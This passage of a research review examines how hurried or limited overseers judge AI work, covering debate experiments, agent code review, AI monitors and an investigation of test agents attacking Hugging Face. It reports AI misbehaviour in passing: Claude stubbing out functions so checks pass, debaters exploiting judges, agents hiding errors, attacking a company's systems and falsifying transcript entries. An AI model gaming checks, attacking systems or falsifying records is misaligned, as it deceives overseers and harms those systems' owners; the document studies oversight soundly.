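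*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes what the challenger has to do. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. Suppose there are 100 claims, one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

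$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. The prover can't show that the estimates are wrong, because it can't find the false claim either.

A dishonest estimator could use the same method against an honest prover, marking down 100 true claims by one percentage point each, which is too little to dispute claim by claim. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold after such small changes. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the underlying problem as unequal effort, since a dishonest strategy that takes little work can force an honest opponent to do an enormous amount. Within its limits, prover–estimator debate makes the effort required of each side comparable.

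Faults in a record are usually easier to find than faults in a long chain of reasoning, because a model that reads line 412 sees the warning. But some faults in a log appear only when someone combines hundreds of lines that each look normal, and those could be as hard to point to as the errors in the physics arguments.

### Judges with the whole story and 90 seconds

The first experiments with human judges on long texts were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY collection. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters. They also picked up to three quotations of at most 250 characters each.

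The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could open the whole story during that time. Some judges also saw quotations for both answers, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took a judge to its place in the text.

| What judges had besides the story | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 63% to 70% |
| Quotations | 72% to 74% |
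| Quotations and arguments | 68% to 72% |

(The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer.) Quotations helped, but the arguments made no difference or hurt slightly. In a survey, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

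The arguments also took time away from the story. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 375 words in 90 seconds. Two full-length arguments and their quotations come to about 370 words, so a judge who read them all would have had almost no time left for the rest of the story.

However, most judges didn't use all of their time. The median judge who saw quotations and arguments took 57 seconds, and in a pilot study, setting the limit at 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. Like the labelers who looked for flaws in summaries, these judges seem to have stopped when they felt they had done enough. Parrish and colleagues add that even 120 seconds may have been too short to change how people approached the task.

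Perhaps debate fails when neither side has to answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a counter-argument to each argument. They also selected the 16 best judges from a group of 32 and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 75% of the time when they had only the story and quotations, and 72% to 73% when they also had arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments still didn't help when the researchers changed the scoring to encourage unsure judges to abstain.

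### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard questions from the same collection but never let the judge read the story itself. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the system verified. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

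Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. A session was about 1,000 words long and took about four minutes to read, while the story would have taken nearly 20.

Michael and colleagues had no clock, so they gave judges a reason to be brief. A judge's score was

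$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they had asked for. A judge who skipped the exchange and said "50%" would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so by this measure the judges would have done better not to consult a single human expert at all. They were too often confident in the wrong answer, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time.

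In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were language models. As before, the judges couldn't read the text, and debate did better than consultancy. Stronger models judging debates reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

### What the two designs can and can't tell us

Only Parrish and colleagues' judges were in a state of effective partial observability. Michael and colleagues created ordinary partial observability by hiding the story, in order to imitate a judge who knows much less than the debaters. It would be easy to conclude that debate helps with missing information and not with a lack of time, but the experiments differed in other ways too:

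| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story | Open for 90 seconds or up to 5 minutes | Hidden except for quotations |
| Debate | One argument each, later with one counter-argument | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | Yes |
| Comparison group | Same story and quotations, no arguments | A single consultant, wrong half the time |
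| Effect of debate | None, or slightly negative | 84% correct instead of 74% |

The most important difference between the studies is their comparison groups. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for someone who already has the relevant quotations and can look around in the story, while Michael and colleagues measured what an opponent adds for someone who would otherwise depend on one unreliable adviser. Neither study tested the other's comparison, so both results could be right. The verified quotations may even have accounted for much of the benefit in Michael and colleagues' debates, since no group saw the quotations alone.

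Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their debaters had to expect another round, in which the opponent could expose a lie. Parrish and colleagues' judges may also have given the arguments little attention because they learned more from skimming the story.

If skimming competes with debate in this way, the length of the record should matter. In 90 seconds, a person can read about 7% of a 5,000-word story and search the rest for keywords. In the same time, they could read less than 0.04% of a million-word log. Even with access to the whole log, they would be in nearly the same position as a judge who sees only what the debaters quote. Debate might therefore help hurried judges more as records get longer, but none of these experiments varied the length of the text enough to test this.

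Other research supports the idea that debate needs a gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that when the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A hurried evaluator has access to the same information as the debaters but knows less of it, and a fair test would need to reproduce that. It could give judges a very long record and five minutes, then compare the results of a full debate with the results of showing the same quotations without comment.

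### Newer experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues also ran their own experiments, which collected 507 human judgments. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debate had at most 600 words and took less than two and a half minutes to read.

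Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant. The debate group happened to start about ten points lower, so comparing gains favors debate more than comparing final accuracy does. Even 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate first brought no further improvement.

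An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested people with strong opinions about COVID-19. With debate, they judged claims correctly 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Carro and colleagues, however, found that debate helped some AI judges and made others worse.

These judges lacked knowledge more than time, and the researchers gave them no long record to read. The results show that people can learn something from a few hundred words of argument, even if it contradicts what they believed. The researchers didn't test what the judges would have done with the same amount of time and a document to search themselves.

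### Does a hurried judge reward persuasion?

A judge who can't check much may side with whichever debater sounds better. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start. They cite psychological studies of people's tendency to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Some found that time pressure affects this tendency, but another did not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that judges may defer too readily to the AI, as some radiologists did.

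Parrish and colleagues found direct evidence that superficial features of an argument influenced judges. Judges chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more often for every extra quotation. The arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so favouring longer ones did not help judges choose correctly. Training on verdicts like these would therefore favour longer arguments with more quotations.

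When Khan and colleagues selected debaters for their ability to persuade the judge, the judge became more accurate. The same selection made judges less accurate in consultancies, where a single consultant argues without an opponent, and it helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with skilled human debaters. In debates, judges were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 and 84% with people, but in consultancies they were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 and 74% with people. The study was too small to confirm either difference on its own. Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also found that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates. Persuasive skill seems to do less harm when an equally skilled opponent can answer.

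In all three studies, however, the judges could not read the source text, and Michael and colleagues' judges had no strict time limit. Training debaters also produces tricks that selecting among a few ready-made arguments might not. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Another 2026 study found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted) than standard training on an AI's feedback.

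*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method became less successful as the AI grew stronger.

Judges also make mistakes when they hurry through the debate itself. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, even though the whole transcript was on the screen. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's reply.

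Stopping early is particularly risky in a debate because the answer that seems better can change with each statement. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second then replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening exchange, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

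A developer could also discard verdicts that judges aren't sure about. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But judges were that confident in only 27.6% of their verdicts, so the developer would need another way to decide the rest.

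## Developers reviewing the work of software agents

A software agent leaves an unusually full record of its work. The developer supervising it can see every line of code it changed and usually every command it ran. By 2026, agents were producing these records much faster than anyone could read them, so developers had to decide what to read and what to accept on other grounds.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

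Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once and after 11 days had a version that passed all of Bun's tests.

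The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, so the agents translated about 48,700 lines a day. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 91,800 a day. To keep up with the added lines, Sumner would have had to read 190 lines a minute for eight hours a day. At ten lines a minute, the speed assumed earlier for the evaluator with a log, reading them all once would have taken about 210 working days.

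He did compare a lot of the new code with the old code himself. For the rest he relied on other checks:

- Bun already had a test suite with over a million individual checks. Its authors had written it in TypeScript, so it worked on both versions of the program.
- At least two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
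- Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's compiler allows. The agents had about 16,000 compiler errors of all kinds to fix before the program would run.
- Sumner and Claude had spent about three hours working out a guide to the translation, and the reviewing copies compared the code with it.

Sumner also made sure that the tests were running and that none were skipped, and he checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions. When a mistake kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage he asked for all parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins passed the check without doing the functions' work, much as wrong programs passed evaluators' simple tests in Wen and colleagues' study.

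By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before the translation and then broke), and he and his team had fixed them all. Two of them had gotten through in different ways. In one, the agents had set a limit to a temporary value. A comment beside it marked the value as a placeholder for a later stage, but nobody replaced it. Bun's capacity for long filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Anyone who had read the comment would have had good reason to ask about it, so this looks like effective partial observability.

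The other regression came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the instruction inside the line, but Rust leaves that instruction out of the version that users receive. A developer who didn't know this rule could compare the two lines side by side and still miss the difference, and more time would not have helped much.

Translation is a favourable case for this way of working. The old program defined what the new one should do, and most of the tests existed before the agents started. Few projects have either advantage when an agent builds something new. The account is also Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. His count of 19 covers only the regressions that people had found within eight weeks of the merge.

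### Twice the output, with less human review

Most software teams review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can examine, comment on and approve before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

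The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where people's attention went:

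| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without commenting | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Silent approvals roughly tripled, and they look the same whether the reviewer studied every line or only glanced at the title.

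Reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Human review declined across the company's work as a whole, about 90% of which carried the AI label by the end.

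Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use throughout the period, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", however, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little previous stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

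### What a flat revert rate can mean

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, did not rise, and across the company it declined slightly. If less human review had let more faults through, that share should have risen. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%.

One interpretation is that quality held. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and the coding models improved over the same months. Consistent with this, AI-written pull requests needed no more rounds of revision than others. Developers who merged one were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase over the next one or two weeks than to open a new feature there.

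The other reading is that people had not yet found the faults. A developer can only revert a change after somebody notices that something is wrong with it. If we ignore faults that people repair in other ways, then roughly

$$\text{share reverted} = \text{share faulty} \times \text{chance that someone notices}$$

A company would revert 2% of its changes if 4% were faulty and people noticed half of the faults, or if 8% were faulty and they noticed a quarter. If a company reads less of its code, its share of faulty changes could therefore double without changing the revert rate. Users and automatic alarms also catch faults, so the share of faults noticed may not fall as fast as the share of code read. But some faults, such as an address with its end cut off, may trigger no alarm for months.

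In He and colleagues' estimates, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. This might mean that the new code had more faults, or equally that developers with AI finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers had no data that could show which explanation was right. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly, such as code that is harder to maintain.

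That seems right, so the flat revert rate is fairly weak support for the optimistic reading. The company changed both how the code was produced and how closely people reviewed it at the same time. It could separate the two effects by having experienced developers read a random sample of merged changes from each period line by line and comparing the faults they find.

### Plans, passing tests and a quick look

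Company records show whether somebody approved a change but not how they decided. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used software agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers started with professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk.

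The developers did much of their oversight before there was anything to review, by setting limits on what the agent could do and working out a plan with it. They then watched some of the work as it happened and reviewed the result afterwards. Reviewing agent-written code was difficult, so they used shortcuts.

One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This saves a lot of reading, since a plan may be a page long when the work runs to thousands of lines. It works as long as the agent follows the plan and anything that goes wrong can be seen in the plan. In the database example, the plan would have been to "copy all customer records", and the agent did copy them all. The shortened addresses could not have appeared in the plan, because nobody intended to shorten them.

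Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This shortcut is only as reliable as the tests. Bun's million checks existed before the agents wrote any code, and they still missed 19 regressions. If the agent writes its own tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can appear in both the code and the tests, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

Skimming is harder to document than either of these because the only record it leaves is an approval. Developers may not know themselves how much they took in. We would expect to find skimming among the silent approvals in He and colleagues' data, but we can't tell from the data how common it was.

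Dhanorkar and colleagues find that developers settle for efficient oversight instead of perfect oversight, and that research on ideal supervision no longer reflects practice. On this view, the shortcuts are a necessary adaptation. No one could have read the translation of Bun as fast as the agents wrote it, so requiring developers to read all of it would have effectively banned the project. A developer may also learn more from an hour of well-chosen tests than from reading a few hundred lines of code.

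Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about where such adaptations lead. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. A developer who stops writing code gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. Someone who approves routine steps all day also gets used to deciding quickly, and people do not easily switch to slow, careful thinking when an unusual step appears.

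They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers' poor approvals become training data and make later agents harder to oversee. The evaluator's ability also declines in this loop, whereas the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model stayed the same throughout training.

The two papers share an author, Samir Passi, and take similar positions. Mitchell and colleagues accept that shortcuts are practical and useful. It is still unclear whether saving attention this year reduces what the same person can notice next year. Much of the evidence that it does comes from other work, including a study of people who wrote essays with AI. Seventeen interviews can show that developers use certain shortcuts, but not how many faults they miss as a result. To find out, researchers would have to test the same developers on code with known faults before and after a year of working with agents.

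Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to build in deliberate pauses at important decisions and to help users keep track of what is happening. They want employers to rotate the people overseeing agents, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their own skills. Some of this may be worth doing even if the decline is small. But in laboratory searches, forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets, so a pause that gives the reviewing developer nothing new to look at may achieve little.

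### The evidence is often in the log

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention. Developers already use AI for this. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, 25% to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% to choose between pull requests.

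Reading an agent's log can only help if the log contains signs of the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such signs in 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A person who had read the right lines in time might have stopped many of these runs. In the other 28%, the log held no such contradiction, so the person would have needed information from elsewhere.

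The errors also tended to occur early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. A developer reading backwards from the failure would often have to go through most of the log to find the cause.

A separate copy of a language model annotated each log in this study, so the percentages depend on how well the model read the logs. Wang and colleagues compared its results with human labels for 88 of the runs. In 37 of them, the model placed the origin of the error before the step that people marked as decisive, which is possible because the two labels are defined slightly differently. The researchers also left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

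### Choices the user never heard about

Agents make many decisions that their users don't ask for and may never notice. An agent might drop incomplete records before an analysis, for example, which changes the group of people that the result describes. The decision may be reasonable, but the user would probably want to know about it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called AgentMonBench for monitors, meaning models that read an agent's work and report decisions a person should check. It has three parts:

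| Part | Material | What the monitor has to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | Software whose written requirements lack certain conditions | Important behaviour that the requirements leave open |
| SilentSwap | Software with five deliberate changes in behaviour | Departures from the written requirements |
| FeedbackTrace | Real sessions between users and coding agents | The decision that the user objected to later |

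The researchers built SilentSwap so that the software's existing tests pass both before and after each change. One change, for instance, replaces a rule that counts only exact answers with one that also accepts answers of similar meaning, so a score now means something different. A developer who took passing tests as proof would be wrong about all 500 changes.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the record for the monitor. A program cuts the record into small pieces of evidence, each with its original wording and location. It then groups pieces that belong to one activity, such as a request, the action that followed and the response. It gathers related activities under a shared task or purpose and records the links between them. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it cannot invent or reword anything. The monitor reads the organised version and reports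 the decisions it selects as important, with references to the original record.

On FeedbackTrace, the eight models' average score for identifying the right decision rose from 0.42 out of 1 with the ordinary record to 0.47 with the organised one. Their average score for pointing to the right evidence rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Seven of the eight models improved on the first score, and all eight improved on the second. But the best score for identifying the decision was only 0.52, so a developer who relied on one of these monitors would miss a large share of the decisions that users cared about.

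FeedbackTrace takes its answers from users' complaints, so it includes only decisions that somebody eventually noticed. A monitor would be most useful for the decisions that no user ever noticed, and real sessions can't supply those. The other two parts partly make up for this with artificial cases. Sun and colleagues scored the monitors but not the people who would use them. They give five examples from real research tasks, which is enough to illustrate the idea but not to show how much time it saves.

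### A summary is another way of not seeing

Reading a summary instead of the log changes the developer's observation function, so the developer sees only what the summary includes.

Suppose a model summarises the log of 1,000 lines with three warnings, and its summary mentions the problem 80% of the time. A single evaluator who reads the summary misses the problem 20% of the time, compared with 73% for one who reads 100 lines at random. With ten evaluators, random reading works better. If each reads a random 100 lines, the chance that they all miss the warnings is about 4%, whereas if they all read the same summary, it is still 20%.

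The 20% is also unlikely to be spread evenly. A summariser may always report failed commands but never mention shortened values, so every reader who relies on its summaries would miss all the shortened values. In training, this has the same effect as any other blind spot that evaluators share. If the agent writes the summary itself, it could again hide errors and pad logs, as in the installation examples.

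Links to the evidence help developers catch false claims in a summary. If a summary claims that all addresses are intact and links to line 412, the developer can open the line and see the warning. Links don't help with omissions, which were also the harder problem in the summaries of novels. To look for omissions, a developer can read a few random passages of the log and check whether the summary leaves out anything important in them. Doing this for ten minutes also lets the developer estimate how far to trust the next summary.

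### Selective review

A developer can also leave some outputs to automatic checks and send only the doubtful ones to a person. How much work this saves depends on how well the system separates its doubtful outputs from its sound ones, which is different from its accuracy. Two systems can differ in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, yet one may need people to review 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability.

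Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 outputs. One is right 90.0% of the time and the other 90.3%, so they make 100 and 97 errors. A developer who wants no more than ten errors left in either batch reviews the outputs, starting with those the system rates as least certain, until they have found 90 errors in the first batch and 87 in the second. If the first system's uncertainty ratings are a poor guide to its errors, the developer may have to review 392 outputs. If the second system's ratings are a better guide, 296 may be enough. That saves about a quarter of the review work, and hardly any of the saving comes from the difference in accuracy.

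This assumes that the reviewer catches every error they are shown. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' clinic did, about 37 errors remain in each batch instead of ten. Even reviewing all 1,000 outputs would leave about 30, so no method of choosing which outputs to review could reach the goal. Before advertising a certain reliability after review, a developer also needs to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

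People and trained agents may also adapt their work to the rule that decides which changes get human review. If a company lets changes of under 50 lines skip review, both have a reason to stay below that limit. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

Reviewing a random sample of the skipped outputs would also help. In the second batch, 704 outputs skip review and ten of them are wrong. A person who checks 50 of the 704 at random has about an even chance of finding at least one error. This removes few errors, but over many batches it shows whether the number of errors among the skipped outputs is growing.

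### Seventy thousand messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. Two were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

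The three investigators had far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. At 30 seconds each, the messages and files alone would take about 583 hours to read. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Reading eight hours a day, they would have had 144 hours between them, enough for about a quarter of the messages and files and none of the transcripts.

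OpenAI initially invited the team for only two of the six days, at the end of July. It invited them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data and run further experiments. During another two days in mid-August, it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because the investigators had pointed out gaps. The extra time on site therefore also brought more information, which METR praises OpenAI for sharing. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

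The investigators used AI models to sort the messages into categories and analyse the transcripts. METR says that the scale of the data forced it to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". One classifier was so poor at telling two kinds of activity apart that the investigators merged the categories. In a post that The Code republished, an investigator adds that the analysis agents often left out key details, were wrong or sounded too sure of themselves. These agents were about as capable as the agents in the incident, but each could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. They therefore had the same problem as the human readers, and the investigators had to judge reports that were each based on a small part of the record.

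METR also used random samples, which do not depend on a model's choice of what is important. In one, it examined 30 of the agents' records and found a particular feature in nine, which puts the true share between about 15% and 49%. A sample of this size can show that something is common, but it has only about a one-in-four chance of including an event that occurs in 1% of the records.

Some of the investigation's limits did not come from a shortage of reading time. The data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale, so even someone who read every line would have read some false ones. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. Fortune (2026) reports that critics asked why the investigators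 had only six days and such a narrow brief. A longer stay would have eased the shortage of reading time, and a wider brief would have supplied missing information.

Readers of the published report see even less of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from it. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased others.
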